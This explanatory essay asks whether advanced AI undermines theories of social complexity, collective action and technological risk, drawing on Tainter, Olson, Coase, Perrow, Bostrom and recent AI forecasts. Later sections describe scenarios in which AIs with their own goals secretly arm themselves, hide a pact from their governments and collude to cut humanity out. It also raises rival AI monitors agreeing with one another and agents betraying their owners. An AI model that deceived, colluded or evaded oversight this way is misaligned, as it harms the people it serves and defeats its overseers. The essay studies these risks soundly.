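# Whether advanced AI undermines existing theories of complexity, coordination and risk from technology

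## The three theories and what would count as undermining them

Social scientists have long-standing theories of why societies grow complicated and sometimes collapse, why groups miss outcomes that all their members would prefer, and how people come to live with dangerous inventions. These theories describe people of ordinary ability working through institutions. Advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across most intellectual work, would introduce a different kind of agent, and those who worry about its dangers disagree over how much of these theories would still hold. Stephen Casper argued in *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* (2025) that keeping AI safe is a never-ending institutional struggle. A reader replied under the post that most coordination problems can be solved "by being smarter".

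Neither of them said which theories would have to fail for the reply to be right. The three in question are Joseph Tainter's theory of complexity and collapse, the theory of collective action, and a looser group of theories about technological risk.

### Complexity and its rising cost

Tainter, an American anthropologist, set out his theory in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). He uses "social complexity" to mean the number of distinct roles, institutions, rules and technologies in a society, and the organisation that ties them together. Roman (2023), in *Theories and Models*, lists its usual signs, including specialised occupations, central control, the rule of law, monumental building, trade and a flow of information between groups. Collapse is a rapid loss of an established level of complexity. It need not be a disaster for everyone, since a state may break up into smaller units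 that look after themselves better than the state looked after them.

The theory consists of four claims. First, societies are problem-solving organisations, which respond to problems such as a drought or a hostile neighbour by adding a granary, a tax office or a standing army. Second, running these additions takes energy in the form of food, fuel and labour. Third, more complex societies need more resources per person, because farmers also have to feed clerks and soldiers. Fourth, investment in complexity eventually brings diminishing marginal returns, meaning that each further unit yields less benefit than the one before, because people adopt the easiest and most effective solutions first.

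Let B(C) be the total benefit that a society draws from complexity C, and K(C) the total cost of maintaining it. Adding complexity is worthwhile as long as B′(C) > K′(C), meaning the next unit brings in more than it costs. Diminishing returns mean that B′ falls as C grows, so B′ eventually falls to K′. A society that keeps adding complexity past that point makes itself poorer. It also has less in reserve for the next shock, and its members begin to question what they get for their taxes. Then peasants revolt, provinces break away and the state collapses. Tainter's fuel figures illustrate the fall in B′. After adjusting for inflation, a dollar invested in energy production yielded about 2,250,000 British thermal units in 1960 and only 1,845,000 in 1976.

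Why would a society not simply stop at the best point? An anonymous reviewer presses this question in *Your Book Review: The Collapse of Complex Societies*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, and pieces together an answer from remarks that Tainter scattered through the book. Farmers can give up their worst fields. Governments find it much harder to drop what they have taken on, because citizens come to regard each benefit as the minimum, and because every new tax sets off a contest between people who avoid it and officials who close the loopholes. The reviewer thinks that this irreversibility does most of the work in the theory, and is annoyed with Tainter for never putting it at the centre. The complaint seems fair, and it matters for AI: a technology that made administration cheaper would touch the theory at one place, and a technology that helped governments dismantle old administration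 would touch it at another. (Whether complexity really begins as a response to problems is a separate dispute, among archaeologists above all.)

### Why groups fail to get what they all want

Part of what Tainter counts as complexity is organization that gets people to act together, so his theory overlaps with the theory of coordination. One of his cases is Chaco Canyon, in present-day New Mexico, where crops from high and low ground became available at different times of the year, so the region's farming groups could all gain by trade. If each of several hundred groups had found its own partners, tracked their harvests and made its own arrangements, they would have duplicated an enormous amount of work. Tainter argues that they supported a single administration because it did the job with less effort.

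In a coordination problem, members of a group decide separately and end up with a result worse for all of them than one they could have reached together. The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two villages fish the same lake, and each can either limit its catch or fish freely. Each cell in the table shows village A's yearly income first, then village B's.

| | B limits its catch | B fishes freely |
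|---|---|---|
| **A limits its catch** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A fishes freely** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B limits its catch, A earns 5 by fishing freely and 3 by limiting its own. If B fishes freely, A earns 1 by doing the same and 0 by limiting its catch. Fishing freely is better for A either way, and the same reasoning holds for B, so both fish freely and each earns 1 when it could have earned 3. Any payoffs ranked in this order give the same result. Neither village has made a mistake, so it is not obvious that cleverer villagers would do better. An enforceable fine of more than 2 for fishing freely would make limiting the catch the better choice for each village, whatever the other did. But somebody would have to watch the lake and collect the fines, and both villages would have to trust that person.

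Mancur Olson extended the point to large groups in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). For example, a valley of 1,000 households needs a flood wall, and every $100 spent on it prevents $500 of damage, spread evenly across the households. If every household contributes $100, each saves $500. But a household's own $100 saves it only 50 cents, because the other $499.50 goes to its neighbours. It does better to let the others pay, since the wall will protect it anyway. Olson called this free riding. He argued that large groups of self-interested people would not provide for their common interest unless someone compelled them, as a state does with taxes, or rewarded only contributors, as a trade union does when it insures its members. Small groups can avoid the problem, because one member may gain enough from the wall to build it alone.

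Ronald Coase's article *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) uses the example of a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's crops. Suppose one more steer earns the rancher $50 and ruins $80 worth of crops. If the law makes the rancher pay for damage, the rancher does without the steer. If the law lets cattle roam, the farmer can pay the rancher between $50 and $80 to do without it, and both come out ahead. So when bargaining is free and rights are clear, the parties reach the arrangement that wastes least, whoever held the right at the start, though the initial right affects who ends up richer. Coase was mainly interested in cases where bargaining is not free. Transaction costs are the costs of finding partners and of negotiating, monitoring and enforcing an agreement. The bargain over the steer is worth $30 to the rancher and farmer together, so they won't make it if it costs $40 to negotiate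 and police.

Even when bargaining is easy, an agreement can fail because a party cannot credibly promise to keep it. This is called a commitment problem. For example, the rancher may take the money this spring and bring the steer back in the autumn. Such agreements need something that makes the promises credible, and courts, reputations and hostages have all been used for this.

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist, asked how some communities manage shared resources without state coercion or bargaining between private owners. *Governing the Commons* (1990) collects cases of shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation canals, some of which their users had kept in good order for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule of 1517 forbade any citizen to send more cows to the alpine pasture than he could feed through the winter, a limit that neighbours could easily check. Ostrom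 drew eight design principles from the cases that lasted. They include clear boundaries around the resource and its users, rules that fit local conditions and that users can help to change, monitors who answer to the users, penalties that start small and rise with repeated offences, and cheap ways of settling disputes. Her work is better seen as a careful study of Olson's exceptions than as the refutation of Olson it is sometimes taken to be, because her most durable commons had a stable membership whose conduct others could observe, and the users had created the missing incentives themselves.

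### Living with dangerous inventions

Theories of technological risk differ from one another more than theories of coordination do. The sociologist Charles Perrow wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) after studying the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He classified systems by their interactive complexity and how tightly coupled they are. Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. Tight coupling is a lack of slack, meaning that steps follow one another so fast, and with so few substitutes, that nobody can stop a failure from spreading. A dam is tightly coupled, but its parts interact in ways that engineers understand. A university has many unforeseen interactions but also a lot of slack, so a failure in one department seldom spreads to others.

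A nuclear plant has both properties. At Three Mile Island a relief valve stuck open, but the control room indicator showed only that the command to close it had been sent. The operators thought the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. Perrow called such an event a normal accident, meaning one that people should expect from a system of this kind however careful its staff are. Extra safety devices may not help, because each one adds parts that can interact. Reorganising the staff does not solve the problem either. Operators need freedom to improvise when parts interact in unforeseen ways, but tight coupling requires strict central command, and Perrow thought an organisation could not properly have both.

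In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology early in its life, but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive. His example was an early British royal commission on the motor car, whose members worried most about the dust that cars raised from untarred roads. Because foresight is so poor, he advised people to prefer technologies whose faults they could discover quickly and correct cheaply, rather than try harder to foresee those faults.

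Both writers deal with societies that survive their mistakes and can learn from them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered mistakes that a society cannot survive. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn and never putting them back. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). The hypothesis is that the urn holds a black ball, a discoverable technology that devastates civilisation by default. Bostrom's best-known illustration is a nuclear weapon that anyone could make at home from common materials. Nobody knew in advance that nuclear weapons would require enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to produce.

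Much of the argument depends on the words "by default", which Bostrom uses to describe a world where governments have only limited power to stop individuals from doing harm, states cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that somebody would use the weapon. A world with far stronger policing and global governance might survive drawing the black ball. The hypothesis is therefore partly a claim about coordination, and a change in how well states and people coordinate would alter the danger even if the technology stayed the same.

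### Three ways to undermine a theory

Someone who claims that AI will make a theory obsolete may mean that the theory is false. They may mean that it has been true until now, but AI will remove a condition it depends on. Or they may mean only that AI will change the quantities in it, so that the same theory gives a different forecast. People switch between these claims when they argue, although each needs different evidence.

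Showing that a theory is false is the hardest way to undermine it, and AI may have little to do with it. To refute Tainter, a critic would need to find societies that kept adding offices and rules to solve new problems without a rise in cost per head or a fall in returns. Archaeologists or economists could already look for such societies. The prisoner's dilemma can't be refuted by evidence of this kind, because its result follows mathematically from the order of the payoffs, and no discovery about AI will change that. But the claim that an actual situation, such as a race between two AI companies, has payoffs in that order can be false.

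If a condition that a theory depends on no longer holds, the theory remains true but has nothing to apply to. Coordination problems require at least two parties who decide separately. Bostrom uses the word singleton for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. Under a singleton, there would be no separate great powers to be in a prisoner's dilemma with one another. Perrow's theory depends on interactions that operators cannot follow in time. It would not apply to a plant whose AI controller could follow all of them, provided that the controller did not itself introduce new interactions that nobody could follow. The reply to Casper is most naturally read as a claim that AI removes a condition in this way, the condition being human-level intelligence. Casper in effect answers that intelligence was never the relevant condition.

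A change in quantities is more modest, but it may matter most in practice. In Tainter's theory, a rich new source of energy lets a society sustain more complexity and delays collapse, but the curve of diminishing returns keeps its shape. AI that did the work of clerks and lawyers at a tenth of the price might do the same. In Coase's example, if the cost of negotiating and policing the bargain over the steer fell from $40 to $10, the farmer and the rancher would strike it, and Coase's theory would still hold.

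The line between changing a quantity and removing a condition is not sharp. In the lake example, if the income from fishing freely while the other village holds back falls from 5 to 4, the dilemma remains. If it falls to 2, each village does best to limit its catch when it expects the other to do the same. The dilemma then becomes a problem of trust, which is much easier to deal with. A large enough change in payoffs can therefore have consequences as great as a refutation would, without refuting the theory.

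### Obsolete theories and good outcomes

People who think the old theories are obsolete may be optimistic or pessimistic about AI. In the exchange under Casper's post, the reader who thought that greater intelligence would solve most coordination problems also wrote that they did not expect things to go that way. They thought much depended on control and on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. If both failed, today's institutional problems would also disappear, but "in a way that removes us completely from the picture". Someone who thinks the theories still hold can likewise be calm or frightened, because under the conditions the theories describe, societies have absorbed electricity, aviation and (so far) nuclear weapons, but have also had arms races and meltdowns.

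| | Expects things to go well | Expects things to go badly |
|---|---|---|
| **The older theories lose their hold** | AI systems strike and keep bargains that people could not, and new wealth pays for complexity | AI systems escape control or push people aside, and theories of human society lose their subject |
| **The older theories still apply** | Institutions learn to manage AI through rules, inspection and accidents that people survive | Companies and states race, failures spread, and institutions grow costlier without catching up |

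Casper belongs toward the right of the lower row because he expects AI to proliferate and some of its developers to be malicious or reckless, and he wants governments to build the capacity to cope. A person could consistently choose different rows for different theories, for example by holding that AI will bring transaction costs close to zero, leave Tainter's curve where it is, and make Collingridge's dilemma worse by shortening the time between a technology's invention and its spread.

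### What AI agents can do in late 2026

How soon any of this will be tested depends on how capable AI agents are. These are systems that use tools to take a series of actions toward a goal, with little supervision at each step. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its latest results on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in the rest of its title that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on press accounts of METR's results, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced this measure, put OpenAI's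 earlier model o3 at around 110 minutes and the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months.

METR times human experts on each task, has the agent attempt the same tasks several times, and fits a curve of the agent's success rate against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures how difficult the work is, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading it as the time an agent can work alone. The tasks used to build the measure come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check whether the agent succeeded. The human times are those of skilled people who are new to the project. An agent's success rate varies widely even among tasks near its horizon. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of tasks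 of roughly that length and always failed on another third. By May 2026, METR considered horizons above 16 hours unreliable on the tasks it then had. The November update has longer tasks, but as Faisal notes, most of its human times are estimates, so "a working week" is a rough figure.

Results on ordinary work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded on 46% of internal research tasks of two to four hours and 35% of those of four to eight hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam used company data to calculate the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time, a stricter standard than METR's 50%. He got about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI, while extrapolations from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long. The OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty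 tools, and part of the gap exists because insiders do their own work faster than METR's newcomers would. Still, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI and found that none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

Agents do worst where success is a matter of judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, and the staff found none of them useful. Negotiating a treaty or deciding which government office to abolish looks much more like that task than like fixing a program, so long time horizons on software are fairly weak evidence about the abilities that matter to the theories of complexity and coordination. But models are improving at the design task. Faisal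 reports that every model from a year earlier was "clearly below the bar", while Anthropic's Opus 5.5 is now "borderline above".

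## The case that advanced AI makes the older theories obsolete

The weak results of today's agents on open-ended work are only weak evidence against the reply to Casper, because the reply was about "systems vastly more competent than humans". Oliver Habryka wrote it on LessWrong, the forum he runs. He thinks that once such systems exist, and if people can control or align them, building institutions and getting states to cooperate will become a quite different task.

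### Coordination failure as a shortage of intelligence

Habryka stated his conclusion more fully than his reasons. Spelled out, the argument might run like this:

1. Groups miss outcomes that all their members would prefer because people do not know what others want, do not foresee where their separate choices lead, and cannot check whether others keep their promises.
2. Greater intelligence would supply the missing information, foresight and means of verification.
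3. AI will bring far greater intelligence within a few decades, and people will be able to direct it.
4. So the institutional struggle that Casper calls never-ending will last a few decades at most.

Missing information spoils many real negotiations. *LLMs as Trusted Mediators*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of two AI companies that might both be willing to pause their work. If Lab A admits that it could accept a six-month pause, Lab B can exploit the admission. Lab A would like to offer to pause if B does too, but it cannot tell whether B's answer is genuine. If the talks fail, each lab has revealed some of its strategy. A language model that both labs trusted could receive their positions in private and announce a pause only if both would accept it. This would help, but some information would still leak, because a lab that said yes and got no deal would know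 that its rival had said no. Both labs would also still have to keep to the pause.

Information, foresight and verification may not be all that is missing. The two villages on the lake know every payoff in their table and still overfish. Habryka claims only that intelligence can solve "most" coordination problems, which allows for exceptions, but the argument holds only if the exceptions are minor.

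*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that the total research effort of AI systems is growing about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4%. If that continues after AI effort catches up with human effort, a century of technological progress could happen in less than ten years. The expected benefits include longer lives, great wealth, and tools for "unprecedented levels of coordination, cooperation, and competent governance". In its newsletter, Forethought makes the more modest claim that AI could soon make it much easier for groups to find deals that benefit everyone and to hold one another to account.

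Yet *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mainly argues against leaving everything to these tools. Some dangers will arrive before any superintelligence that people can trust. Some agreements, such as a promise to share power, are feasible only before then, presumably because a state that already controlled a superintelligence would have little reason to sign. People also would not speed up along with the technology. If the events of the last century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. So even if AI eventually makes cooperation easy, existing institutions may have to make the most important decisions first.

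Habryka would probably agree with much of this, since he also expects a "crunch time" of a few decades. He conceded that "institutional challenges" of some kind will remain afterwards, but he expects people to hand them to a successor, perhaps AI systems, a civilisation that relies on them, or people with enhanced intelligence. He compared the change to the spread of democracy and the internet, which forced governments to work differently, and said he cares whether institutions make good decisions, not whether the present ones survive.

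The concession weakens his argument more than he seems to allow. If the successor has institutional problems of its own, then theories of coordination will still apply, even if no longer to us. Democracy and the internet are also awkward examples, because they changed how governments work without getting rid of free riding or broken promises. He can still claim that people alive today will have little influence over such problems after a few decades. That may be right, but it does not show that coordination will be easier for whoever is making the decisions by then.

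### One agency at the top

Some people who hope that AI will end destructive competition want a single agency that can overrule the competitors, rather than relying on them to become wiser. Bostrom described the general idea in *What Is a Singleton?* (2006). A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a set of moral norms with effective enforcement. It must be able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory, including taxes and who gets which land. Bostrom thought that a singleton could prevent arms races and wasteful races to colonise space, but he warned that if it goes bad, the whole civilisation does too.

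The blogger Scott Alexander made a more emotional case in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), named after the child-devouring god in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*. In one of his examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month if the water were clean. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so together they earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month, and if every owner installs one, each earns $700. Then one owner switches his filter off. He earns $999 while the others earn $699, so others copy him. Once 300 owners have switched off their filters, they earn only $700 each, the same as when everyone used one. But however many have done so, each remaining owner still gains $299 by switching his off, so earnings keep falling towards zero.

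Alexander saw the same pattern in arms races, schooling and politics. Where people compete hard for one thing, those who sacrifice everything else for it get ahead, and the rest must follow or fail. He named four restraints on this process: spare resources, physical limits, the fact that competitors must sometimes please people to win, and coordination. He expected technology to weaken the first three. Coordination within a group does not help enough, because the group must still compete with other groups. He concluded that only a power above all the competitors could stop the process, and he hoped for a superintelligence that shared human values and would tend the world like a gardener.

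Alexander fully accepts the older theory of collective action and wants to remove one of its conditions, that the parties decide separately. His remedy does not involve making the fish farmers cleverer. His argument is therefore quite different from Habryka's, although both expect superintelligence to end the same problems.

Eleven years later Alexander helped to write *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario in which something like this happens. The United States and China race to build superintelligence, and the story has two alternative endings. In the ending where the Americans slow down, the two countries' AIs jointly design a third, Consensus-1, to enforce a treaty. Its duty to enforce the treaty takes priority over any later orders and any attempt to retrain it, so neither government could break the treaty by ordering it to ignore violations.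 States have never had a court that could reliably make them keep their agreements, so a working Consensus-1 would solve a commitment problem that diplomats have always had to work around.

In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, a follow-up scenario written with the same group, Consensus-1 has to run on most of the world's AI chips, so factories must make new chips that can run nothing else, which takes nearly a year. Until the first ones arrive, governments shut down about 90% of the computing power used for AI and cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips, because inspectors can check both measures by eye. The economy falls into disarray, and some people want to abandon the treaty.

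Whoever controls the agency at the top controls everyone else, and much of *AI 2027* is about this danger. In the story, the leading American company and the government set up an Oversight Committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President. The whole committee must approve any change to the document that sets out the AI's goals, and all members can read one another's conversations with the AI, so that nobody can use it to plot against the rest. They need these rules because some of them daydream about taking over the world, and an executive could have the AI build successors secretly loyal to him. These safeguards are familiar from constitutional law, and they work only if people who distrust one another manage to set them up before the most powerful AI arrives.

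The scenario also gives surprisingly little support to the idea that better verification is enough for an agreement. By December 2027 in the story, AIs do most of the research on both sides, and they are confident that devices attached to the chips could reveal cheating. The two governments still don't reach a deal until later, because neither wants to appear to give in or fully believes the devices would work. In the scenario's words, "the main problem is not technical but political". A story is not evidence about the future, but this one was written by people who take superhuman AI more seriously than almost anyone, and they did not find it plausible that cleverness alone would bring the two sides together.

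Casper doubts that any one coalition will monopolise the technology. He notes that nuclear weapons could have given one country a form of world domination in the 1940s, but no country achieved it. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, meant that scenario as a forecast, not a recommendation. The scenario ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the group's account of what should happen instead, the United States and China first strike a verified deal to prevent a runaway intelligence explosion, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. The proposal would also force more openness from AI companies and spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Human governments would have to solve the hardest coordination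 problem before they had superintelligence to help them.

### An agent for everyone

Séb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind, hopes for nearly the opposite. His essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), written in a personal capacity, starts from the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that central planners lack the local, often unspoken knowledge that people reveal only through their choices. Krier thinks that imagining advanced AI as one giant mind repeats the planner's mistake. He expects a great variety of specialised systems, because using the most general model for every task would cost too much. Each person would have an agent that learned their preferences and bargained for them with millions of others.

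Suppose a child with asthma lives on a street that delivery trucks use. The family's agent would broadcast a price for driving a diesel truck past the house, the neighbours' agents would do the same, and the truck's agent would compare the total with the cost of a detour. If a woman went into labour, the agents would waive the charge for her trip to hospital. This is the same bargain as Coase's over the steer, but making it would cost almost nothing. Krier suggests that negotiations that now cost $10,000 in legal fees might cost pennies.

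He also thinks agents could solve Olson's problem of organising large groups. If a factory wanted to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could instantly form a coalition and name one price for their consent. This works well if the residents have a right to clean air, because the factory must pay them. But if the factory has the right to pollute, the residents must pay it to stop. As with the flood wall, each would prefer that the others paid, and fast communication does not remove that temptation.

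Residents who hold a right may also demand too much for it. Krier's example is a developer who needs the consent of every homeowner in a neighbourhood. Each homeowner would privately enter the lowest payment they would accept, and software would turn the figures into a single offer that paid everyone the same amount if the deal went through. Krier argues that nobody would therefore gain by exaggerating, but the homeowner with the highest minimum could. Say three homeowners would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000. The lowest equal payment acceptable to all is $30,000 each, or $90,000 in total. If the third homeowner suspects that the developer would pay up to $120,000, she can enter $39,000 and probably get it, since the total would be $117,000. Krier also proposes a regular tax on whatever value people claim, which would make exaggeration expensive, but someone would have to set and collect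 that tax.

The richer party may have the better agent. A reader of the Cosmos Institute, which published the essay, worried that a more powerful agent could cheat the payment system or bribe its enforcers, and that AI agents might differ in intelligence far more than people do. Krier expects the price of agents to fall so far that the differences stop mattering, and points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. Until then, governments could give poorer people vouchers for agents, much as they provide public defenders. The comparison with phones is weak, because a phone works just as well when someone else has a better one. In a negotiation, an agent that is slightly better at guessing the other side's limit can take most of the gain, so people would have reason to keep paying for the best one. Vouchers would help, but their value would have to rise as the rich bought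 better agents.

Giving everyone equal agents would not make the bargains equal. Krier accepts that a poor farmer might sell a right cheaply to a rich factory because he needs the cash. *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, an essay otherwise sympathetic to this kind of bargaining, also points out that Coase's theorem alone says nothing about fair distribution. Krier leaves the allocation of rights to existing law and democratic politics, with agents helping citizens deliberate. He also keeps a state to enforce contracts and to stop people whom nobody can bargain with, such as someone planning to release a pathogen. He admits that people with political power cannot credibly promise not to abuse it later, and hopes that public records and automated audits would help deter abuse.

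Given these concessions, the proposal looks more like an application of one of the older theories than the end of them. Coase described what would happen if transaction costs were low, and Krier thinks AI will make them low. Some transaction costs may even be worth keeping. The effort of applying for a job used to signal interest, but another of the institute's readers observed that AI has made it trivial to send out many tailored applications, so employers find it harder to tell who is really interested.

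Hayek's argument may also work against Krier. If an agent can learn that a family minds loud music on Sundays but not on Saturdays, and can put a price on it, the knowledge is no longer unspoken, and a planner with access to the agents could use it too. One reader similarly suggested that central control might fail under people but succeed under an AI. Whether advanced AI favours markets or planners may therefore depend on the political question of who is allowed to see what the agents know. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* seeks a middle position. It favours spreading power widely, because more people can then gain by trading with one another, but warns against fragmenting government so far that nobody can organise large projects through taxation.

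### Agreements that leave people out

If AI systems do become extremely good at making and keeping agreements, people would have to hope to be included in them. In 2019 the computer engineer Wei Dai suggested on LessWrong that AIs might coordinate easily by merging their goals.

AIs with different designs, goals and owners might compete furiously and still cut people out of whatever deal they reached. Outsiders have failed to foresee how others would cooperate in simpler cases too. A tiger that kills a child finds that every adult in the band attacks it, at great risk to themselves, though the child is already dead. Foragers who raid a farming village and kill anyone who might pursue them later meet mounted professional soldiers, whom thousands of farmers in other villages have spent years equipping. Peoples in Africa and Asia saw the European powers constantly at war with one another, yet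 those powers divided up much of both continents more or less peacefully. Events would have proved a Native American adviser "disastrously wrong" if he had proposed to register his people as a nation, sign treaties and rely on the European balance of power for protection.

In each example, the losing side could not have foreseen how the winners would cooperate, because it had never met anything that cooperated so well. If the comparison holds, our inability to imagine a pact between rival AIs is poor evidence that they could not make one. This also makes the argument hard to test. A comment under *Coordination explosion before intelligence explosion*, a short post about AI as an aid to cooperation, raises the possibility that AIs could overpower humanity through superhuman cooperation alone, without being more intelligent than people.

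*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* tells a story of this kind. An American AI called Agent-4 and a Chinese one called Deep-2 have both developed goals of their own. They secretly build up weapons and then contact Elara-3, an American AI that serves its developers. The three agree to divide outer space, with half for Deep-2, a quarter for Agent-4 and a quarter for the United States and its allies, so humanity permanently loses three quarters of what it might have had. Consensus-1 will enforce this agreement as well as the public arms treaty. The White House knows about the division of space and accepts it, but Deep-2 and Agent-4 tell their host governments only about the treaty.

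Agent-4 and Deep-2 would probably have lost a war, but they got most of the prize because Elara-3 cared about the people who would die in one. An AI that shares human values may be at a disadvantage in bargaining with AIs that don't, as a parent is with a kidnapper. Krier's agents would instead be tempted to make comfortable arrangements with one another that harm their owners. He relies on competition to prevent this, since owners would replace a disloyal agent with a better one. That works if some agents stay loyal and owners can tell which ones.

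Another reader in the discussion of Wei Dai's post noticed that the winners in these examples kept fighting among themselves, farmers against farmers and Europeans against Europeans. Perhaps better coordination creates a larger, more complicated world with harder coordination problems, and AIs would be in the same position. The first reader to reply wondered whether conflicts at least become milder, from foragers who killed all the men of a rival band, to kingdoms that took tribute, to modern states with laws of war. AIs might then fight mostly by hacking and propaganda, and the loser would surrender quickly. He was much less sure of this trend, and the two world wars are hard to fit into it. But AIs would not have to make peace with one another to exclude people, just as Europeans colonised much of the world while still fighting among themselves.

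It is also uncertain how much coordination contributed to these victories. The hunters had spears, and farming fed far more people per square mile than foraging did. Britain fought the First Opium War without European allies and won largely because it had better ships and guns. Smallpox had killed much of the Aztec capital's population before Hernán Cortés captured the city in 1521. Other evidence better supports a role for coordination. Cortés had only about a thousand Spaniards, and tens of thousands of the Aztecs' local enemies fought beside them. European governments agreed on rules for claiming African territory at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, and eight powers sent troops against the Boxer Rebellion in China in 1900. But European solidarity had limits. When Ethiopia defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896, many of its soldiers carried modern rifles obtained from European states,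 including Italy.

These causes are difficult to separate, since building a warship or feeding an army takes a lot of cooperation. The examples show that people who organise on a larger scale tend to defeat those who do not, but they don't show that rivals of equal strength cooperate better as they become more intelligent. This difference affects which safeguards would work. If AIs would prevail mainly through numbers and weapons, people could protect themselves by limiting how many copies run and what machinery they control. But if the danger lies in how well AIs cooperate, having rival AIs monitor one another would offer little protection, because they might agree to work together.

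## The case that the older theories still apply

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform most work, but over decades, and they expect companies, courts and regulators to deal with it much as they dealt with earlier inventions. They consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, an incoherent idea, but they recommend roughly the same obvious precaution as people who fear it, which is to limit what machinery AI systems control. Other people also think the old patterns will hold and find this alarming, because those patterns include arms races and environmental ruin.

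### Slow adoption and human control

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a better AI model changes little by itself. Developers have to build products from it, and then people and organisations have to change how they work, which usually takes longest. Electricity, for example, had hardly any visible effect on productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned whole buildings around production lines, and they also had to change how they hired, trained and managed workers.

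Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve through experience, but they took more than two decades because developers could not let them learn by crashing. Even harmless uses spread less than headlines suggest. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

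If adoption is this slow, Collingridge's dilemma becomes milder, because people would find many of AI's faults early enough to correct them easily.

Narayanan and Kapoor want to limit AI's power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but are far more powerful, because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another tool, so they compare AI on its own with people who use it, and doubt that it will often do much better. They predict, for example, that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams at forecasting elections, because chance limits accuracy and good forecasters are already close to that limit. They accept that AI's capabilities may grow indefinitely, but think people can stop capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power.

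The methods for keeping AI under control come mostly from existing engineering. Programs get access only to what a task requires, auditors test them before and during use, circuit breakers halt them when they cross a safety limit, and designers make their actions reversible. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every decision, since that person would soon approve them without checking. But they expect more and more jobs to consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking that they do it. In Tainter's terms, this is a large increase in social complexity, with new roles and rules that take resources to maintain. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the danger of a "runaway bureaucracy", but their case for control assumes that this supervision will remain worth the resources it takes.

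Narayanan and Kapoor are also fairly relaxed about competition. Meatpackers, steamboat operators and mine owners once competed by neglecting safety, because other people bore the cost of accidents. Regulation ended this by making the companies bear that cost, much as a fine would in the example of the two fishing villages. Self-driving cars have followed a similar course. Waymo was cautious and leads the industry on safety, Cruise took more risks and fell behind after it lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Social media went worse, because it was hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm had caused a particular harm. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others social media.

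On races between countries, they compare AI to nuclear power. A reactor accident mostly hurts the country that built the reactor, so governments gain little by neglecting safety, and nuclear power never had an arms race. But the comparison works only because they leave out military AI, where one would most expect the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma.

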